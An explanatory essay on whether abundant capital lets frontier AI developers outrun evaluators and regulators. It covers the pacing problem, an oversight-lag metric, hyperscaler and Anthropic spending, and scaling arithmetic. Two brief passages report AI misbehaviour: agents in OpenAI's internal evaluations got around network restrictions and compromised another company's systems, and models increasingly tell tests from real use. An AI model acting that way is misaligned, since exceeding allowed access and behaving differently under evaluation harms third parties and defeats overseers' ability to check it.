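# Does abundant capital let AI developers outrun oversight?

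## What it means to outrun oversight, and where capital comes in

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at any given time. Only a handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frontier developers decide when to train a model and when to release it. Outside evaluators, some public and some private, test the models or check the developers' safety practices. Regulators write and enforce binding rules. AI funding also comes from outside venture capital. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists corporate investment, public funding, debt, private credit and special-purpose vehicles (companies set up to hold one project's assets and debts) among the channels of funding for AI's computing infrastructure.

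Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, and that no structure connects them. Evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot halt a release. Governments can regulate, but only inside their borders. Investors could in principle price in risk, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think they more often reward speed.

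A developer outruns oversight when a new capability is in wide use before evaluators or regulators have an adequate response to it. Commentators who otherwise disagree suspect that money contributes to this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up, and that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Dave Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace, but agreed about the incentives and blamed a few companies "in an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". These claims about motives don't establish how much time capital takes away from oversight, or who loses that time.

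### The pacing problem and the dilemma of control

The worry predates the present AI boom. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, described what legal scholars call the pacing problem. Technologies develop at an accelerating rate, while the legal institutions that might oversee them are, "if anything, slowing down", as legislatures deadlock, regulation ossifies, and courts take a long time to act. As a result, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules, and others get no meaningful oversight.

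Whether developers outrun oversight depends on how fast technology changes and how fast the law does. Marchant has evidence on both, which Andrew Askland summarises in the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). The evidence on technology is the exponential growth of computing power and similar gains in reading and writing DNA. The evidence on law is a US air-quality statute in which Congress tied compliance requirements to ozone standards and made no allowance for those standards changing, although the same statute orders the Environmental Protection Agency to update them periodically. No well-funded start-up caused that failure. Some of the slowness comes from the law itself, so anyone who blames capital has to explain what it adds to a gap that would exist without it.

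Askland considers whether the law might wait until a technology is close to market. One reason not to wait is lock-in, where other economic and technical systems come to depend on the technology and significant change becomes difficult or impossible.

David Collingridge had described that trap three decades earlier, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarizes his argument that controlling a technology requires both knowing that it has, or will have, harmful effects and still being able to change it to avoid them. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows what to change. Later the harms are plain, but control, in Collingridge's words, "has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 its makers could easily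 have altered the design, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now everyone can see the effects, but changing the car means changing much else.

Collingridge thought forecasting was hopeless and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to undo. Croy objects that following this advice requires the forecasting that Collingridge gave up on. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have said which path would be cheapest to correct. Croy thinks knowledge comes gradually, and that many if not most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

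Frontier AI looks more like Croy's middle ground than like the car in 1908. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those test results were a usable sign before release, but such signs are getting harder to read. Bengio and colleagues also find that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed.

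### Capital intensity and capital abundance

Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge counted capital intensity among the marks of an inflexible technology, along with long lead times, large unit size and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such technologies may be economical once they are running, but if building them turns out to be a mistake, society is slow to respond and controlling them is expensive.

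Capital intensity is how much capital an activity needs for each unit of output. For frontier AI, it is what a developer must spend on chips, data centres and power to build a model. On its own, a high cost makes it harder to outrun oversight, because developers need time to raise the money. If a data centre big enough for the next model costs $10 billion and a developer can raise $2 billion a year, the developer waits five years and most would-be rivals never start. Regulators have the same five years. If investors instead provide the whole $10 billion in one round, the data centre costs the same, but the developer no longer has to wait for the money.

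The second case differs in capital abundance, meaning how easily and cheaply developers can raise money. High costs keep firms out and slow down those that get in, but easy funding removes that constraint. Frontier AI currently has both high costs and easy funding. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. The same article calls the frontier developers commercially fragile because they depend so heavily on continued market confidence. If they lost that confidence, a frontier model would still cost a great deal to build, and the cost would slow development again. The two explanations can therefore be distinguished, at least in principle. If abundance is the cause, a funding drought should slow development even if the cost of building a model stays the same.

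Capital intensity has a different effect once the money is spent. Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knows how much a mistake would cost to correct, because less is lost if the decision was wrong. He also described a "hedging circle", in which energy planners build supply for the demand they expect, consumers adjust to the new supply, and the forecast comes true. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* raises the similar possibility that heavy investment in AI may create pressure to speed up automation in order to justify what investors have already paid. If this is right, abundant capital gets a data centre built sooner, and the high fixed cost then makes it expensive to leave idle. The mechanism is plausible, but its size is an empirical question.

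### Response window, response time and oversight lag

To say how much any of this matters, one needs something to count. The following terms are home-made bookkeeping, and not an established measure.

- The **response window**, W, is the time between the first usable sign of a new capability and its use at scale.
- The **response time**, R, is the time between that same sign and an adequate response by evaluators or regulators.
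- The **oversight lag** is R − W. When it is positive, the developer has outrun oversight.

Suppose evaluators can foresee a capability in January because a smaller model already shows part of it. The capability is in wide use by July, but an adequate rule doesn't arrive until the following January. Then W is 6 months, R is 12 months, and the lag is the 6 months from July to January when people are using the capability without an adequate rule.

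W and R are both measured from the same sign, so the date of that sign doesn't affect the lag, which is the date of the adequate response minus the date of wide use. If evaluators had spotted the capability three months sooner, in October, W would be 9 months and R would be 15, and the lag would still be 6. Earlier warning helps only if somebody uses it to start the response sooner or to delay the release.

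R combines several delays. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other physical machines, distinguishes an observational lag, an institutional lag and a third lag for distributional effects, and proposes measuring institutional response time directly. An incident at OpenAI shows why the observational lag should be recorded separately. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. Recognition alone took about two months, even inside a company with full access to its own systems. They rightly treat this as one dated case of a delay worth recording;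 it doesn't show how long recognition usually takes.

After recognizing a capability, a regulator still has to respond, and an adequate response takes more than technical understanding. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes the capability to intervene as a mixture of technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A regulator with excellent engineers but no legal authority can understand a capability well and still be unable to act on it, so R keeps running.

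A positive lag is easy to over-read. It means that a capability was in wide use for some months without an adequate response, which is compatible with nothing bad happening in those months. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the point with two intervals. One, τ_capability, is the typical interval between consequential changes to AI systems in use. The other, τ_response, is the time needed to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. When

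τ_capability < τ_response,

there is what they call control lag. But existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may postpone deployment until the response is ready. So the inequality does not show that safeguards fail. (Nor is a lag of zero an all-clear. W runs until use at scale, and some harms need only one user.)

The inequality does not show that things are getting worse, either. For that, Sienicki and Sienicki compare rates. Let C_AI stand for the consequential capabilities of AI systems and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, institutions and governments to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. The gap between them is

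G = C_AI − C_control, so that dG/dt = dC_AI/dt − dC_control/dt.

The gap widens only while capability grows faster than control. It may stay within a safe margin for some time even as it widens, or it may hold steady but have been too wide from the start. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that there is no common scale for measuring capability and control. Until one exists, G is a way of organising the question, and the claim that capability is growing faster than control needs separate evidence.

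To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the first sign of a new capability appears every 6 months. Each capability reaches wide use 6 months after its first sign and needs 12 months of work from regulators. Times in the table are in months from the first sign of capability A.

| Capability | First sign | Wide use | Response ready, separate teams | Lag | Response ready, one team | Lag |
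|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| C | 12 | 18 | 24 | 6 | 36 | 18 |

Change comes faster than response in both cases. The lag stays at 6 months if each capability has a separate team, but it grows by 6 months with each new capability if one team takes them in turn. Whether the lag grows therefore depends heavily on how much work the overseers can do in parallel, which depends partly on their budgets.

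### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for something close to that queue. It builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the uncertainties, incidents and capability changes left over from the last one. To make it visible, they propose that developers publish two numbers for each new generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it fixed beforehand. The review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They chose "check" over "understand" because understanding, unlike a review, may have no end.

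The time spent building a model and the time spent checking it do not exactly match W and R. Building starts with a training run, which may come well before or after the first usable sign, and ends when the model is ready for release, possibly before anyone outside the developer uses it. Checking is only one part of R, since a regulator may still have to write a rule afterward.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the comparison of review time with building time as a warning indicator, not a fixed threshold, and see no reason in principle why an adequate review must take less time than training. The binding part of their scheme is a separate rule, which the developer publishes in advance, on what reviewers must have completed before the next consequential step. They expect gaming, since a developer could start timing the building work late or define the review so narrowly that it omits awkward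 questions, so they want an independent supervisor to time both. They derived this proposal from practice, such as refereeing and bank supervision. They find that several theories of governance reach similar conclusions by another route, but say that none of those theories establishes that the measures will work.

A review also needs people to do it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define three useful terms in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, though they apply them to the oversight of AI research as AI systems take over more of the work, which is a narrower subject than regulation. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight that people actually achieve, which can fall short of capacity if an organisation leaves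 some of it unused, out of negligence or to save money.

More spending can raise both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions to review. Automation also frees human researchers to spend more time on oversight, but Chan and colleagues note that they could spend that time advancing capabilities instead. Outside the company, a grant that lets an evaluator hire twenty engineers adds capacity but does little to improve R if the developer won't let them see the model.

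### Which term the money moves

In the earlier example, evaluators could foresee the capability in January. If extra funding speeds up development and brings wide use forward from July to April, W shrinks from 6 months to 3 and the lag grows from 6 to 9. Costly delay also keeps W shorter than it would otherwise be. A developer might have held the model back until October so that testers could finish, which would have made W 9 months and the lag 3. If idle data centres and contracts for future computing make those three extra months too expensive, the developer releases the model in July and W stays at 6 months.

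Political spending lengthens R. A campaign that delays the rule by six months raises R to 18 months and the lag to 12. If a campaign weakens the rule until it is no longer adequate, R keeps growing even after the law passes. Funding for evaluators shortens R, as long as the evaluators also get access and someone with authority acts on what they find. High costs might also shorten R, if large data centres are conspicuous enough for regulators to anticipate a new model and start work early.

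## How much money is being spent, and on what

The largest sums in AI go to capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The biggest spenders are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres at very large scale. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of their quarterly results. That was 84% more than a year earlier and about five-sixths of what they spent in all of 2024.

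### Data centres and chips

The table gives each company's spending and its own full-year guidance. Microsoft's quarterly figures are the total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | +114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
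| Microsoft | about $45bn | about +30% | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | over $210bn | +84% | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

Since July only Microsoft has lowered its guidance, by $5 billion. It had the money but couldn't get the data centres, which it blamed on other companies delivering capacity late. The guidance for 2027 has no figures yet. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down.

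This spending has nearly used up the hyperscalers' spare cash. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion. Its operations brought in about $42 billion, and it spent roughly $1.21 on capex for every dollar of that. The quarter also included a European Commission fine and a large bill for inventory, so the ratio somewhat overstates the usual strain. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

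The $210 billion covers more than frontier AI. About 65% of Amazon's capital spending went to its cloud division, which also runs ordinary business software for customers. Frontier developers use only part of the AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving users.

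Capex figures also leave out some data centre spending. Meta is paying only 20% of the cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, which is about $41 billion in total. Other investors are paying the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

The timing also matters for the test proposed earlier, whether a funding drought would slow development. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If investors stopped paying tomorrow, developers could still use the hardware already in place for several years, so a drought would slow the growth of compute well before it reduced the amount.

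### What Anthropic has raised

Frontier developers rent much of their compute from hyperscalers. The same data centre can appear in both Amazon's capital spending and Anthropic's compute bill, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

Anthropic's accounts are public because it had to file an S-1 registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares in November 2026. Its valuation rose steeply before the listing. Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, according to the investment firm InterCapital. In February 2026 it raised another $30 billion at $380 billion, in a round that the institutional investor GIC (2026) co-led. The $65 billion Series H round in May valued the company at $965 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*.

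The public sale was bigger than planned. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth about $64 billion at the top of the range. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, for about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company. The price and the number of shares both rose in the final week, which is a direct sign of abundant capital. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares to its suppliers. The five sales in the fourteen months since September 2025 total about $226 billion.

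Before the November sale, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). By the end of September, it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Revenue now pays for most of the running costs. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, and that a donation-matching programme added $2.0 billion in non-cash charges.

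Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculate that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. In early 2025 the figure was $2.51, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Some of the third-quarter increase came from a higher price for the same compute, so a rising compute bill is an imperfect guide to how much compute a developer has.

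The S-1 also reports an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, which got a lot of attention but has almost no bearing on Anthropic's ability to pay its bills. Parekh traces about $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes, which are debt that turns into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. The operating loss for the same half was $693 million. Anthropic earned more than that in interest on its savings, about $1.1 billion according to Kedrosky (2026) in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*.

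### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent computing capacity over coming years. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. By the end of 2030, $451.6 billion will be due in total, and nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

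Anthropic could pay the first year's $70.7 billion twice over from the cash and credit it had in September. But if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the 17 quarters to the end of 2030 would bring in about $288 billion, and Anthropic would have to find the other $163 billion from savings and new capital before paying any staff. The company therefore needs to grow, as it says in its S-1. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed bills with the freedom many of its customers have to cut their usage or leave at little or no notice. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected.

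Anthropic's $900 billion in commitments are not all equally binding, so that figure considerably overstates what the company must spend. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors find that about $213.8 billion, or roughly a quarter of that total, depends on conditions such as a supplier securing finance or permits, or is in contracts that one side can end.

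### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI's commitments have been larger relative to its revenue than Anthropic's. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports their recollection that OpenAI once had $1.4 trillion of commitments on annualised revenue of only $20 billion, or $70 of commitments per dollar of yearly revenue. Anthropic's ratio is about $13, based on four times its third-quarter revenue. The comparison is loose, since the figures come from different dates and may not count the same kinds of contract, but OpenAI's revenue had only passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

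SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and in October reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh credits to its AI business. Part of that business is renting chips to Anthropic, a competitor. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that between May and October Anthropic agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. SpaceX's third-quarter accounts show one unnamed customer paying $5.0 billion, or 34.5% of revenue, which puts total revenue at about $14.6 billion. Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. If that is right, money that investors supplied to Anthropic is paying for a rival frontier developer's data centres.

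### How much goes to research and training

None of these totals separates the compute used to build better models, which matters most for the pace of development, from the compute used to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
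|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| Total spending | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
| Research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and other costs | 30% | 43% | 38% |

Research and training compute was the largest of these items at all three companies. Z.ai was spending on it at a rate of about $370 million a year, roughly an eleventh of Anthropic's $4.1 billion. The two Chinese companies' figures come from documents they published to list their shares. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports, but its revenue estimate turned out to be close to the $4.6 billion in Anthropic's S-1.

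Anthropic spent more on research compute in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, even as serving customers also took far more compute. Revenue in those six months was about 14 times what it had been a year before. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, which puts research and development at about $4.5 billion or more.

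That figure is still an upper bound on what it spent on capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful. Research and development at an AI company also includes safety research, which uses the same chips, and the accounts don't separate the two.

### Money that comes back to the supplier

Some of the money invested in AI developers returns to the investors as sales, an arrangement often called circular financing. Forlini describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors at once. The buyers in the $26.0 billion share sale in November were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, all of which sell cloud computing or chips, or make parts for them.

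Suppose a chip maker pays $1 billion for shares in a developer, which then spends that money on the chip maker's chips. The accounts show a $1 billion investment and $1 billion in sales, but the chip maker has swapped chips for shares, with no net transfer of cash.

Circular financing doesn't weaken the claim that capital speeds up development, since a developer can train a model on chips bought this way just as well as on chips that a pension fund paid for. But it does make a large funding round weaker evidence that many independent investors have judged the business worth the price. It could also hide the start of a funding shortage, since a supplier with unsold chips has its own reasons to keep a customer in business.

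In November, at least, most of the money came from buyers other than suppliers, who bought about 22% of the $119.5 billion of shares sold and paid the same $83 a share as everyone else.

### Who bears the risk

When hyperscalers paid for data centres out of their own cash, their shareholders bore the risk that demand would fall short. As their spare cash runs down, more of that risk moves to lenders, companies that guarantee the loans, and people who buy shares in the developers.

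Anthropic's building programme is a good example of how other companies now borrow to fund an AI developer's expansion. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, borrowed by other companies.

1. A special-purpose vehicle gets commitments of $34.5 billion from lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages.
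2. It buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.
5. The holders of $30 billion of senior debt get their money back first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.
6. The holders of the other $4.5 billion get paid last and have no guarantee.

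The unprotected lenders receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest senior portion. The difference is a rough market price for the risk, though Epoch AI notes that it reflects both Broadcom's guarantee and the right to be repaid first. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for the data centres that will house the chips. A company called Fluidstack will rent those buildings on Anthropic's behalf, and Google has promised to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack defaults.

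These guarantees make the debt cheaper, but they don't spread the risk very far. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might miss its payments just as the racks lost their resale value and Broadcom and Google lost AI sales. Google would be exposed as a shareholder, a supplier and a guarantor.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The November share sale supports that conclusion for Anthropic. Smaller companies may be having a harder time. Cape Fear Advisors quote Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as writing in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres. Musk rents out compute in competition with such companies, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. But Anthropic also warns in its own filing that some suppliers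 depend on outside finance and might deliver late or not at all, which could delay even a developer with plenty of money.

Public shareholders take on the risk but gain little control. Under Anthropic's share structure, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the shares sold to suppliers normally carry no votes. Shareholders who think the company is moving too fast cannot outvote the founders. They can sell their shares, and if enough of them did, the company's next round of capital would be more expensive.

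## How far extra money speeds up AI capabilities

Money makes a model more capable only indirectly. A developer has to spend it on chips and the power to run them, use the chips for experiments and training runs, and get a better model from them. Developers lose some of the money at each step, and some steps take about as long for a rich developer as for a poor one.

### From money to chips

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), this was equivalent to about 100,000, then 400,000, then 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Measured in H100s, capacity grew roughly fourfold a year.

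A single developer can grow that fast because it can rent chips that already exist. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for itself, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic got the chips much sooner than it could have built a data centre, but the deal did not add to the world's supply. The industry as a whole grows more slowly: the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

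The leading developers can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of what was operating at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, Epoch AI calculates that their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

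Competition for existing chips also raises their price. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Epoch AI suspects that demand from these two companies was the main cause.

### From chips to capability

Developers use some of their research compute for the final training run that produces a model. They use most of it for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), partly because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

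Scaling laws describe what a developer gets for its training compute. When researchers train larger models on more text, the models' error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve. In its simplest form,

L = L₀ + a·C^(−b),

where L is the error, C is the training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the removable error, and another tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Equal steps of improvement therefore cost ever larger sums.

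Epoch AI's trend figures show how quickly developers have been climbing this curve. The two spending figures come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |

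The first three rows are consistent with one another. If spending grows 3.5-fold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, compute grows about 5.2-fold, which is within Epoch AI's range of four to six. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations. But the fivefold trend may not describe the past two years well, because there is little public data on the training of closed models after early 2025.

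Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since then, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, has risen by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although more compute for initial training still helps.

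Algorithmic efficiency improves when better algorithms or better data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. A method that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three in which the compute needed for a fixed result halves every six to eight months, so efficiency grows three- to fourfold a year. For one of these, *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the falling price of a given benchmark score and adjusted for cheaper hardware. They also warn that much recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*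 gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for matching a capability that an earlier model already had. That range probably applies better to developers who are catching up than to those at the frontier, because copying is usually easier than leading.

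Some of this software progress depends on money too. Earlier research credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations in small models and searched the literature for others, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest appears only at larger scale. In their experiments the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM. When they raised the compute 30-fold, the advantage grew to 26 times. A developer with few chips could know all the same algorithms and still miss most of the benefit. (The experiments were tiny by frontier standards, so applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.)

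### How many months a bigger budget saves

Suppose a capability needs an amount of effective compute E*. A developer has E₀ today, and its effective compute grows by a factor g each year, so it reaches the capability after t years, where

E₀ · g^t = E*.

Now multiply its budget by k, and suppose that effective compute rises in proportion. The developer gets there after a shorter time s, where

k · E₀ · g^s = E*.

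Dividing the first equation by the second gives g^(t−s) = k, so the time saved is

t − s = ln(k) / ln(g).

If g is 4 and k is 2, the developer saves half a year.

Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in training costs by the 1.49-fold improvement in chips and a threefold gain in software gives a g of about 16. With Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold gain in software, g is about 52. If budgets stopped growing and software improved threefold a year, g would be close to 4.

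| Budget multiplied by | Months saved, g = 4 | Months saved, g = 16 | Months saved, g = 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

The faster the underlying trend, the less time a given increase saves, because the developer would have reached the capability soon anyway. These figures also somewhat overstate the time saved. If the price of compute rises by 30% as a developer doubles its budget, the developer gets only 1.54 times as much compute, and at a g of 4 it saves 3.7 months instead of six. Money spent on serving customers saves no time directly.

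A developer that doubles its budget once and then grows at the old rate stays six months ahead of its original schedule. To gain another six months, it has to double its budget again, on top of its normal growth. If it did that every year, g would rise from 4 to 8, and a sixteenfold increase in effective compute would take 16 months instead of two years.

Developers' spending has been growing, so abundant capital has given them more than a one-time speedup. If software improves threefold a year, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would take about 3.1 years with flat training budgets and 1.7 years with budgets growing 3.5-fold a year. If software improves tenfold a year, it would take 1.7 years with flat budgets and 1.2 with growing ones. On these assumptions, growth in spending shortens the time by roughly a third to a half. The effect may well be larger, since software progress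 itself uses compute.

The effect on the response window depends on when the extra money arrives. If it arrives before the first sign, both the sign and the use come earlier and the window stays the same length, although a law with a fixed starting date still takes effect later relative to the technology. If it arrives after the sign, the window shortens by the full ln(k)/ln(g).

Lasting growth in spending shortens every window between the first sign of a capability and its full release. Suppose a model with a sixteenth of the necessary effective compute shows the first sign, and developers release the full version as soon as they have it. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the window is ln(16)/ln(g) years. That is two years if g is 4, one year if g is 16, and a little over eight months if g is 52.

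### What money cannot hurry

The formula treats money as if it became compute at once. Much of it takes longer.

| Step | Lead time | What extra money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Build a gigawatt data centre | About 2 years | Rent or take over an existing site |
| Connect it to the grid | Often several years where the grid is congested | Install generators on site |
| Make chips and memory | Months for an order, years for a new factory | Outbid other customers |
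| Install delivered chips | Weeks to 3 months | Pay for more installation crews |
| Complete a final training run | Several months | Use more chips at once, within limits |
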